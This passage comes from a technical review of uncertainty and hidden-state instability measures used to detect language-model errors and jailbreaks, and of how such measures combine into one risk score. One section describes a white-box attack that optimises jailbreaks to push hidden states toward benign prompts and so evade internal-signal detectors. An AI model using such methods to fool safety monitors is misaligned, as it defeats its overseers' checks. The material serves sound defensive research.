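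Their alternative, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), assumes only that the spread of states across layers carries information about errors. Training determines how to read it. For each token $t$ of an answer, SIVR computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and two measures of spread:

$$v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I), \qquad c_t = 1-\Big\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_{\ell,t}}{\lVert h_{\ell,t}\rVert}\Big\rVert$$

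$\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the token's states across all layers, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The formula for $v_t$ closely resembles EigenScore, but uses the layers of one run instead of ten sampled answers. The second measure, circular variance $c_t$, scales every state to length 1 before averaging. It is 0 if all the states point the same way and approaches 1 as they cancel out. Growth in the states' length affects $v_t$ but not $c_t$.

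In the two-dimensional example, the straight path and the one that turns back consist of the same four points in a different order. Neither measure depends on order, so both paths have a circular variance of 0.17 and, with $\alpha = 0.001$, a $v_t$ of −5.7. The wide detour also has a circular variance of 0.17, because its states point in the same four directions, but its $v_t$ is 3.6. So SIVR measures how spread out a token's states are and can't detect whether the path doubled back.

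The method does keep the order of the tokens, because a small network reads the three values for each token in sequence. The network learns from answers labelled right or wrong. In the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", $v_t$ starts high, settles and then jumps at "Portugal", a jump that averaging over the sentence would hide.

SIVR's average AUROC across twelve datasets was between 0.78 and 0.81 for three models, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for CoE-C. That comparison favours SIVR because CoE-C doesn't learn from labels. SIVR beat the best competing method for each model by 0.012 to 0.041. Its AUROC on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 0.51 and 0.56 for two of the models. SIVR also uses entropy as an input, so these results don't show how well the spread performs alone.

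### Following a prompt's neighbours

The MTK detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tracks where a prompt lies relative to 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. A quarter of the benign ones are hard benign inputs. At each layer, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the hidden state of the new prompt's last token and records the rank of the nearest benign one. If the four closest prompts are harmful and the fifth is benign, the rank is 5. To reduce noise, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. Multiplying all the distances at a layer by the same factor doesn't change the ranks, so the growth of distances with depth isn't a problem.

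The result is a list of ranks, one per layer. Benign prompts tend to have benign neighbours at every layer. Jailbreaks made with an attack called AutoDAN lay closer to harmful requests around layers 16 to 20, then drifted towards benign ones after about layer 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift to competition between the harmful request and the text added around it to get it past safety training.

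MTK fits an anomaly detector only to the lists from benign prompts. The detector flags any list that differs from these, even if its ranks don't change between layers. For example, a plain harmful request that stays among harmful neighbours at every layer would have an unusual but stable list. MTK's score therefore mixes movement with unfamiliarity, which Mahalanobis distance also measures.

On Llama-2-7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks with an optimised suffix, at a false alarm rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on hard benign ones. Tehabsim and colleagues measured a detection rate of just 11% for suffix attacks on Llama-2. They also found that MTK's detection rate can rise steeply with its false alarm rate, so a small difference in calibration could explain much of the disagreement, and neither figure is a reliable guide to MTK's normal performance.

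Zhang and colleagues also attacked MTK itself, with full access to the model and the detector. They optimised each jailbreak to move its hidden states towards those of benign prompts and away from those of harmful ones. MTK still caught 76% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, another open model. Four other detectors that use internal signals caught at most 28% of the attacks aimed at them. One likely reason for MTK's higher rate is that ranks change in jumps, which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, though, and outsiders might find better ones.

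### From one token to the next

While a model writes, a monitor can compare each token's hidden state with the previous one at the same layer:

$$d_t = \frac{\lVert h_{\ell,t}-h_{\ell,t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell,t-1}\rVert}$$

The distance between consecutive tokens' hidden states never stays close to zero for long, because different tokens have different states. A comma after a noun changes the state even when the model is working normally. As with changes between layers, a useful alarm must account for how large the changes usually are.

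Another common measure compares successive next-token distributions $p$ and $q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}, \qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

Each sum measures how far one distribution lies from the average of the two. The divergence ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to log 2 (about 0.69 nats), for distributions with no token in common (*Beyond Entropy*, 2026). If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one step and 0.1 and 0.9 at the next, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

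This measure uses the model's outputs, not its hidden states. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) computes it from the logged probabilities of the top few tokens at each step, so it works when a provider returns those probabilities but gives no access to the model's internals. Applying the same formula to logit-lens distributions from two layers would make it a hidden-state measure.

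The divergence between a model's predictions at successive tokens can be high when the model is certain and low when it is uncertain. After "New", a model may give "York" almost all the probability, and after "York" it may do the same for "City". The two distributions barely overlap, so the divergence is near its maximum even though the model is certain at both steps. When a model writes random digits, all ten may be equally likely at every step, so the divergence is zero even though entropy is high. Keeping only the top few tokens of each distribution makes the first problem worse, because the two short lists may have no tokens in common even when the full distributions overlap.

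### Sensitivity to a small push

Instead of waiting for the hidden state to change, one can calculate what a small change would do. The tool for this is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which token $i$'s probability changes as the $j$th number in the hidden state changes. For a small change $\Delta h$, the change in the probabilities is approximately

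$$\Delta p \approx J\,\Delta h, \qquad J=\frac{\partial p}{\partial h}=\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W_U$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden state and $W_U$ the output matrix. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, turn this into a safety margin. They add up the squares of all the entries in $J$, take the root to get its overall size $\lVert J\rVert$, and define $\delta=\epsilon/\lVert J\rVert$. To a first approximation, no push shorter than $\delta$ can change the probabilities by more than the chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. They also derive an exact formula for the size:

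$$\lVert J\rVert^2=\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \mu=\sum_i p_i w_i$$

The vector $w_i$ is token $i$'s row in the output matrix, and $\mu$ is the average row, weighted by probability. The formula requires no second run of the model.

Oddly, the measure also treats hidden states as stable both at near certainty and when probability is spread evenly over many tokens, but as unstable when a few tokens have similar probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and lie at distance $R$ from $\mu$, $\lVert J\rVert$ is $0.71R$. With a thousand equally likely tokens at the same distance, it falls to $0.03R$, because each squared probability is tiny. It is also close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

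Liu and colleagues' measurements agree with this. Over 309 varied prompts, the margin $\delta$ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens, so it mostly reflected how flat the distribution was. Over 360 prompts chosen because the model was confident, that correlation fell to 0.08, and the margin instead had a correlation of 0.62 with the gap between the logits of the top two tokens. The Jacobian thus adds the most information beyond entropy when entropy is low. This version covers only the step from the final hidden state to the output, so it does not measure how far rewording a request would move that state.

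### Rewording the question

One can find that out by changing the wording and running the model again. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause* with 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions that differ in one detail, and algebra software proves that the detail cannot affect the answer. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats from the first version to the last, so the probability fell by a factor of 2.8.

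Mishra and colleagues called a family "sensitive" if the correct answer lost at least 0.5 nats between the first version and any other. They fixed this cut-off before training any probe. Half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen were sensitive, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, and only 25 families were sensitive in both. The effects tended to be largest when an irrelevant number almost matched the answer. The correct answer to one problem, 6.928 newton-metres, lost 10 nats when the problem mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9. The answer to another, 18 newtons, lost 2.3 nats when the problem mentioned a wall temperature of 18 °C, so matching digits mattered even when the units differed.

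Assigning these labels requires the correct answer, which an operator does not have. Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to predict the label from Qwen's hidden state at layer 18 of 28 and the last token of the question, averaged over the four versions. They tested each family with a probe trained only on the others. The AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the questions. A separately tuned probe that used a single version scored 0.747, so an operator would need only one run.

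The probe predicts instability from where the hidden state lies, without measuring any change. A direct measure would be the spread of the states $h^{(i)}$ across $n$ versions, for instance their average squared distance from the mean state $\bar h$:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h^{(i)}-\bar h\rVert^2$$

In a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a probe trained on the variance of the hidden states across versions had an AUROC of 0.703. In Llama, the best layer for this probe was layer 0, where the vectors only encode which tokens are present, so Mishra and colleagues make no claim for that model.

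The result for Qwen has limits too. The AUROC of 0.760 comes from the best of 28 layers, and 71% of the test families had close relatives among the training families. When the researchers held out a whole area of physics, such as electrostatics, the AUROC was 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels did about as well. The probe made its most confident errors on problems built like sensitive ones but without the nearly matching number. It had apparently learned to recognise types of problem but not this detail, which causes most of the sensitivity.

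The sensitivity seems to have an identifiable cause in Qwen. Disabling four attention units at layer 16 removed the drop in 20 strongly sensitive families and on average reversed it, while accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek.

### A model that corrects itself

When a model writes "17 × 6 = 92. Wait, that's wrong. It's 102," its hidden state and next-token distribution may both change abruptly around "Wait". A monitor that detects such changes could raise an alarm just as the model is correcting its mistake. If the answer were stopped there, the user would be left with the incorrect result, 92.

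These measures do not distinguish a correction from a new error. Jensen-Shannon divergence and the distance between two states are both symmetric, so a shift from "92" to "102" gets the same value as a shift from "102" to "92". Wang and colleagues found that hidden states take longer steps through the layers when the answer is correct, which is another reason not to treat movement as a fault, though their finding concerns layers and not revisions in the text. A detector that uses the whole sequence, as SIVR does, could learn that a jump followed by stable states is often harmless, provided its training data contain enough corrections, but waiting for those states would delay the alarm. The timing of a jump may be as informative as its size.

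### A model that is stable and wrong

Consistent wrong answers are worse for a trigger, because there is no change to detect. In Mishra and colleagues' torque problem, a force of 20 newtons acts on a 0.4-metre lever at an angle of 60 degrees. Llama answered 8 newton-metres in all four versions, apparently because it multiplied 20 by 0.4 and ignored the angle. Qwen answered 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8. Both models were wrong every time, but a check for changing answers would have flagged only Qwen.

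Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *LOCKR*, studied such errors in diffusion language models. Instead of writing from left to right, these models start with a masked or noisy draft of the whole text and revise it over a series of steps, 32 in most of these experiments. Zhao and colleagues extracted the answer to a mathematics problem from the draft after each step. They called an answer "locked in" if it stayed the same from a quarter of the way through the steps to the midpoint, which for 32 steps means nine in a row. Depending on the model and the set of problems, 14.9% to 60.5% of runs locked in a wrong answer.

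To test whether these errors could be detected from hidden states, Zhao and colleagues paired each wrong lock-in with a correct one that had nearly equal values on 18 visible signals, including confidence, entropy and the stability of the answer. Classifiers that used all 18 signals had low AUROCs, between 0.54 and 0.65, as expected, because the matching had removed most of the visible differences. A network trained on the sequence of hidden states up to the midpoint reached 0.77 to 0.84.

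A classifier that read the hidden states from only one moment already reached 0.75 to 0.83, and tracking how the states changed added only 0.013 to 0.036. Since the changes added so little information, the result does not show that wrong answers had undetected instability in their hidden states. Both classifiers also needed examples labelled right or wrong, which a plain distance measure does not.

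The detector was useful as a trigger. When it found a high risk, Zhao and colleagues masked part of the draft again, generated eight alternatives and had a second trained network choose one. This raised overall accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points and took about twice the usual computation. They tested two diffusion models, on mathematics only. The method would need changes to work on a model that writes from left to right, because such a model has no sequence of complete drafts to monitor.

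### What instability adds to entropy

Comparisons of CoE-C with entropy give contradictory results. Wang and colleagues report higher average AUROCs for CoE-C in all four of their subject areas, for example 0.752 compared with 0.661 in mathematics. On Srey and colleagues' twelve datasets, entropy had the higher average AUROC for all three models, at 0.66 to 0.68 compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for CoE-C. The models and questions differed, so neither result establishes which measure is better, but an operator cannot assume that an untrained measure of movement through the layers will improve on entropy.

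Mishra and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they also trained a classifier on entropy. Using only the entropy of the next-token distribution, it predicted sensitivity to irrelevant details with an AUROC of 0.727. The hidden-state probe scored 0.033 higher, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so 135 families were too few to show which predicts better. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly predicted sensitivity just as well as the hidden-state probe, with an AUROC of 0.766. Hard problems, uncertain answers and unstable confidence evidently tend to occur together.

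The sensitivity and correctness probes don't capture exactly the same information. The sensitivity probe still had an AUROC of 0.738 after the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain was removed. Adding hidden states to a set of output signals raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for this gain just includes zero. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable families, the combined detector missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones, while entropy alone missed 64.3%.

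The best reason to measure instability as well as entropy is that a correct answer can lose probability because of a detail that should not matter, as in the floor-area problem. A second version of the question can show this dependence, which a single entropy reading cannot. Neither measure helps with an error like Llama's 8 newton-metres if the model is confident in it.

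## Combining uncertainty and instability into one risk score

A trigger compares one number with one threshold, so an operator who measures both entropy and instability has to merge them. The two measures have different units and typical sizes. On ordinary requests, for example, entropy might average 1.2 nats, while a hidden state might change by 30% of its length from one layer to the next. Each measure also has a value for every token, and often for every layer. The operator converts both measures to a common scale, reduces each to one value per text, and combines them with a fixed rule.

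### A common scale

The usual scale is the number of standard deviations from the benign mean:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the measured value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure on the benign part of the calibration set. Suppose entropy has a benign mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the relative change between layers has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A request with an entropy of 2.0 and a change of 0.30 then has a normalised uncertainty of 2 and a normalised instability of 0.

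Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed without harmful examples, the false-alarm rate at a given threshold depends only on how benign requests score. If a measure is normally distributed over benign requests, 2.3% of them score above 2 and 0.13% score above 3. Few real measures are exactly normal, and one with a longer upper tail will cause more false alarms than these percentages suggest.

Some measures need extra treatment. If a low value indicates risk, as Nikolenko and colleagues found for entropy in Llama and Qwen models, the operator reverses the sign. Changes between layers need a separate mean and standard deviation for each layer. A measure with a fixed maximum may be unable to reach the alarm threshold. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares successive next-token distributions, never exceeds 0.69 nats. With a benign mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15, its normalised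 value can't exceed 1.6, so a threshold of 2 would never raise an alarm.

### From many tokens to one value

The table shows three ways to summarise a measure over a four-token text. The trend is the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

| Normalised values | Mean | Peak | Trend per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 4, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

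The mean is the steadiest summary, but it is the same for all three texts, so it does not show the spike in the second or the rise in the third. The peak shows the spike, and it suits a trigger because the running peak never falls as the model writes. Once it passes the threshold, later text cannot undo the alarm, whereas the mean of a whole answer is available only at the end.

The peak grows with the length of the text, so a long harmless answer would look riskier than a short one. If the values at different tokens were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, the expected peak would be 1.5 over 10 tokens and 2.5 over 100. The operator can correct for length by normalising the peak against those of benign texts of similar length, or by taking it over a fixed number of tokens.

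### Rules for combining two values

Let $u$ be the normalised uncertainty of a text and $v$ its normalised instability. The weighted sum is

$$R = w\,u+(1-w)\,v$$

and a weight $w$ of 0.5 makes it the average. The main alternatives are the larger of the two values, their product, and a classifier trained on labelled examples. The fixed rules disagree even on simple inputs:

| Input | Uncertainty | Instability | Average | Maximum | Product |
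|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The average gives A and C the same score. Only about one benign request in 740 would be as unstable as C, but C's low uncertainty offsets much of that instability. The maximum avoids this problem and ranks C highest, but it gives A and B the same score, although B is unusual in both respects.

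The product of normalised values makes no sense as a risk score. It ranks C lowest, and an input with −2 on both measures, which is calmer than usual, would score 4, the same as B. The quantities multiplied must be positive. One option is to find the share of benign requests that score at least as high on each measure, then multiply the two shares. A small product indicates high risk. For normal distributions, this gives 0.011 for A, 0.0005 for B and 0.0011 for C, which is a sensible order. Multiplying positive numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so this rule is still a sum, but on a logarithmic scale.

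A trained classifier such as logistic regression also computes a weighted sum, but it learns the weights and their signs from benign and harmful examples, so no one has to guess them. The score then depends on those examples.

### When the two measures overlap

Uncertainty and instability tend to rise together, and this affects both the threshold and the benefit of combining them. If each measure has a standard deviation of 1 on benign inputs and their correlation is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

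$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The average of the two standardized measures has a standard deviation of 0.71 if they are independent, because a high value of one is often paired with an ordinary value of the other. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.95. A normal distribution has 1% of its values more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 1.65 for independent measures and 2.21 for correlated ones. If an operator wrongly assumed independence and chose 1.65 when the correlation was 0.8, about 4% of benign inputs would raise false alarms. Input B, with an average of 2, should raise an alarm if the measures are independent but not if their correlation is 0.8, because its second high value then adds little information to the first.

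For the maximum, correlation lowers the threshold instead. The 1% threshold is 2.57 for independent measures, which have two separate chances to be high by accident, and falls towards 2.33 as they become identical. In practice, the operator can skip these calculations and set the threshold at the combined score that 1% of benign calibration examples exceed, which takes any correlation into account.

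When two measures overlap, the second adds less new information, and no choice of threshold can make up for that. Suppose harmful inputs raise uncertainty by one standard deviation and leave its spread unchanged. Uncertainty alone then has an AUROC of 0.76. The next table shows the effect of averaging uncertainty with a second measure.

| Effect of harm on the second measure | Correlation | AUROC of the average |
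|---|---|---|
| Raises it by one standard deviation | 0 | 0.84 |
| Raises it by one standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| None | 0 | 0.69 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.65 |

An equally good but highly correlated measure raises AUROC by only 0.01, and a measure that doesn't respond to harm makes the score worse. However, a trained classifier could still benefit from the measure in the last row. If both measures rise with unusual vocabulary, for example, subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes much of that shared variation and gives an AUROC of 0.88. This works only if the two measures remain correlated in real traffic as they were in training.

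### Entropy plus change between tokens

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, a paper from February 2026, tests one of the simplest combinations. At each token $t$ of an answer, the score is

$$I_t=D_t+\lambda H_t, \qquad S=\max_t I_t$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $D_t$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this distribution and the previous one. The researchers computed both from the output probabilities of the 50 most probable tokens at each step, without using hidden states. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for all models and tasks without tuning, and took the peak, $S$, as the score for the whole answer.

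On the first 300 problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $S$ predicted wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.74. The highest value came from Llama-3.2-1B with fairly random sampling. That model solved only about 28 to 37 of the 300 problems, depending on the sampling, so its AUROC estimates are rough. The 95% interval for its lowest value, 0.657, is 0.55 to 0.76. In larger runs with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.64 to 0.71 on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 0.57 to 0.68 on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages.

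The score failed on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Its AUROC was 0.054, meaning correct answers nearly always had higher risk scores than wrong ones. The model got only about eight of 300 questions right, so this is weak evidence that the score is reversed in general. The researchers' explanation is that most of the model's errors were stable, like the consistent wrong answers that semantic entropy fails to detect.

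Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives a nat of entropy and a nat of divergence the same weight, but the two have very different ranges. $D$ can't exceed 0.69, while the entropy of a distribution over 50 tokens can reach ln 50 = 3.9. A rise in entropy from 1 to 2 therefore outweighs the largest possible change in $D$. The appendix compares the parts of the score for Llama-3.2-1B when it always picks the most probable token:

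| Peak of | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy plus divergence | 0.657 |
| Entropy alone | 0.650 |
| Change in entropy from one token to the next | 0.563 |
| Divergence alone | 0.511 |

The main text gives the last figure as about 0.52. The paper concludes that the score needs both parts because divergence alone fails. The table does show that divergence needs entropy, but entropy alone performs almost as well as the two combined. Adding divergence gains only 0.007, which is tiny next to an interval about 0.2 wide.

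A control experiment in the appendix supports the same conclusion. The researchers shuffled the next-token distributions within each answer, which destroyed the real sequence of changes, and recomputed the score. AUROC fell only from 0.657 to 0.652. The peak score therefore depends very little on how the model's predictions changed from one token to the next, and in this test it essentially measured peak entropy.

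Divergence probably fails because its peak, as the paper reports for this model, is almost the same in every answer. The paper suggests that truncating the distributions to 50 tokens makes it saturate. Even a good answer is likely to contain at least one pair of successive distributions that barely overlap, as in the "New York City" example. Normalising $D$ would give it more influence, but that would more likely hurt the score than help it, because $D$ ranks answers at chance level.

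Answer length also matters. When the researchers took the peak over only the first 50 tokens, AUROC on the full GSM8K set fell to between 0.57 and 0.65. Some of the drop must come from ignoring errors later in the answer, and some may come from the fact that long answers were no longer more likely to reach a high peak. On HotpotQA, where the model gives short answers, the restriction hardly changed the results.

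### Early and late peaks

The position of the peak was also informative. The researchers recorded where the score peaked in each of 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-1B, this time using probabilities for the full vocabulary.

| Position of the peak | Number of answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* calls early peaks "corrective", because recovery often follows them, and late peaks "destructive". Only 14 answers had late peaks, two of them correct, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The finding that early peaks come with higher accuracy is more robust, because it held under all nine definitions of "early" and "late", with gaps of 23 to 41 percentage points.

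Running out of room to fix a problem that starts near the end can't be the whole reason accuracy is lower when the peak comes late. When the researchers looked for the peak within only the first 50 tokens, accuracy was 54% if the peak came in the first quarter of that window and 28% if it came in the second half.

It is less certain that early peaks show a model correcting itself. The peak is the highest value in the answer, so an early peak also means that the rest of the answer was less uncertain than the beginning. The opening words of an answer often have high entropy because there are many ways to start, so some of these answers may have had no error to recover from. The researchers found that at the peak, the gap in log-probability between the top two tokens shrank more in correct answers (by 1.82) than in wrong ones (by 1.05). They interpret this as a sign of decisive revision, but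 a free choice between two phrasings would look the same.

The relative position of a peak is hard to use in a trigger because the length of an answer is unknown until the model finishes it. The peak's position within the first 50 tokens is available much sooner. A trigger could also lower its threshold as the answer gets longer, so that a late peak activates it more easily than an early one. The paper does not test such a rule and presents the score only as a diagnostic tool.

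### Stability and convergence across layers

A method that does use hidden states appeared in March 2026. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, follow each token of an answer through the layers and compare its state at layer $\ell$ with its final state at layer $L$:

$$s_\ell=\frac{h_\ell^\top h_L}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_L\rVert}$$

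This cosine similarity is 1 when the two states point the same way, so $s_L$ is always 1. After smoothing the curve, the method finds its sharpest bend from layer 10 onwards. Bu and colleagues interpret the bend, at layer $\tau$, as the point where the model stops exploring and starts refining its prediction. They compute one score from each side of it:

$$\text{stability}=1-\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_\tau), \qquad \text{convergence}=\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}(s_\ell-s_{\ell-1})$$

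High values of both measures should indicate confidence, and each token's score is their simple average. Bu and colleagues score the answer by summing its token scores, each multiplied by the attention the token receives from one attention head in the last layer. They use the head that spreads its attention most widely. A risk score would need the opposite sign, since higher values here mean a safer answer.

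The convergence formula is simpler than it looks. In the sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\text{convergence}=\frac{1-s_\tau}{L-\tau}$$

Changes in the state between the bend and the last layer therefore don't affect the score, so a state that wavers gets the same score as one that moves steadily. In a 32-layer model with the bend at layer 20, a token with a similarity of 0.4 at that layer scores 0.6/12 = 0.05, while one that has reached 0.88 scores 0.12/12 = 0.01. The token that settled earlier gets the lower confidence score, although Bu and colleagues observed that confident answers settle early.

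Still, the reported results are good. On four sets of questions and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84. It beat semantic entropy in all 24 combinations of model and question set, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it took about one hour, compared with 25 for the sampling method. Weighting tokens by attention always did better than plain averaging, by 0.007 to 0.152.

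The two parts did much worse separately. For Qwen 7B on questions about a conversation, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.511 and convergence alone 0.474, but the combination reached 0.767. Bu and colleagues conclude that the two scores complement each other. That would be surprising, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so if right and wrong answers hardly differ in either part, they should hardly differ in the total. Unusually shaped distributions could explain the result, as could a difference in how the researchers computed the separate scores. Until somebody reproduces it, the result is poor evidence that adding two weak measures yields a strong one. Both parts also describe changes across layers, so the method combines two instability measures and does not include entropy.

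### Multiplying the terms: H-Risk

Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, proposes a product. The H-Risk index describes a simple feedback system that repeatedly corrects its estimate of something it observes:

$$H=\frac{m}{m_0}\cdot\frac{c}{c_0}\cdot\frac{s}{s_0}\cdot\frac{a}{a_0}$$

The four terms measure how close the system is to instability ($m$), how unevenly it responds to errors in different directions ($c$), how sensitive its long-run error is ($s$) and how large its errors are relative to measurement noise ($a$). Each denominator is the value for a stable reference system, so that system has an index of 1. All the terms are positive, which avoids the problem with signs. Tripling any one term triples the index, and so does raising all four by about 32%.

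Overlap between terms is a bigger problem for a product than for an average. The first term is $m = 1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the factor that multiplies the slowest-fading error at each step. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number and the noise stays the same, $s$ and $a$ are both proportional to $1/(1-r^2)$. When $r$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, $m$ grows tenfold and $s$ and $a$ each grow by a factor of about 9.5, so the index counts the same change three times and grows roughly 900-fold.

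Researchers can calculate the index for such a system because they know its equations. A language-model version would need the Jacobians that link each hidden state to the previous one, along with rules for summarising them. Okutomi does not specify those rules. He lists this version as a future target and has not measured it, so there is no evidence on whether the product works for language models.

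The experiments use a different score. Okutomi asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes–no questions from 11 subject areas, using three prompts for each question, two of which allowed the model to abstain. The score adds the spread of the model's stated confidence across the three prompts to a flag for confident wrong answers under the prompt that forced an answer. Computing it requires the correct answers, so it can't serve as a trigger. Okutomi used it to rank subject areas by how much they would benefit from a prompt that encourages self-criticism and permits abstention.

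The rank correlation between the combined score and that benefit was 0.71. The flag alone also had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the spread of confidence, which had a correlation of −0.04 on its own, made no difference. The plain error rate did better, at 0.85.

In another test, Okutomi added a small amount of random noise to the input vectors of three open models and measured how far the final hidden state moved. It moved 0.4% to 6.1% farther for questions with confident wrong answers than for questions with confident correct answers, and all three 95% intervals include zero. An error with low entropy and ordinary sensitivity will get a low score whether one adds the two measures, multiplies them or takes the maximum. Combining measures helps only with cases that at least one of them can detect.

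### Does the second measure help?

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) is the most direct test of this on harmful requests. It takes the hidden state of a prompt's last token at every layer and computes its margin, which measures how far the state lies on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. It computes the margin in three ways: by distance to the average safe and unsafe prompt, by distance to the nearest neighbours in each class, and with a linear probe. Each method gives one margin per layer. *Geometry-Lite* summarises these sequences with 39 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them.

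Some of the 39 features describe position, such as the final margin or the share of layers on the unsafe side. Others describe movement towards the unsafe side from layer to layer, or the overall shape of the path, such as how directly it reaches its end point. The table gives averages over seven safety benchmarks and nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the "unseen" columns, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

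| Features | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks | Detection at 5% false alarms, three hard unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.954 | 0.898 | 29.8% |
| Movement | 0.900 | 0.795 | 27.2% |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.776 | 16.7% |
| Position and movement | 0.955 | 0.898 | 30.4% |
| All 39 | 0.955 | 0.898 | 29.1% |

Movement alone reaches an AUROC of 0.900 on familiar benchmarks, but adding it to the position features improves results very little. This is probably because a prompt whose margins move a long way towards the unsafe side usually ends up there, and the position features already include where it ends up. The only visible gain is in detection on the hard unseen benchmarks, where movement adds 0.6 percentage points.

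Combining layers was more useful than combining kinds of features. On familiar benchmarks, at a false alarm rate of 5%, the best single-layer probe detected 68.6% of harmful prompts and the full method detected 75.0%. A logistic regression that used only the linear probe's scores from every layer did about as well, at 74.7%.

More features also made the classifier less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. On the hard unseen benchmarks, the 13 features based on distance to the average safe and unsafe prompts detected 37.5% of harmful prompts at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 29.1% for all 39 features. On familiar benchmarks, those 13 features were clearly worse than the full set, with an AUROC of 0.883. Sim and Park found that the linear probe separates its training prompts far more sharply than distance to the averages does, but it keeps only 31% of that separation on the hard unseen benchmarks,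 compared with 95% for distance to the averages. A trained combination gives the most weight to the features that did best in training, and an operator who tests it only on familiar data will not notice the loss.

These results don't settle whether combining entropy with label-free instability improves detection. Sim and Park's position and movement features are both measured relative to boundaries fitted to labelled safe and unsafe prompts. A detector without labels lacks such a strong first signal, so adding a second might help it more. The closest evidence is mixed. At a false alarm rate of 10%, Mishra and colleagues' combined detector missed more cases than entropy alone, while Braun and colleagues improved slightly on entropy by multiplying it by their measurements of four kinds of uncertainty.

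*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) compares eight combination rules on simulated sensor data from aircraft engines that wear out. A small neural network monitors the sensors, and a trigger decides when to consult a slow and expensive language model. The risk score can draw on an anomaly score, which measures how far the readings are from the network's expected values, and on the network's uncertainty about its prediction. Neither comes from a language model's hidden states, so the study is evidence about combination rules in general, not about hidden-state measures.

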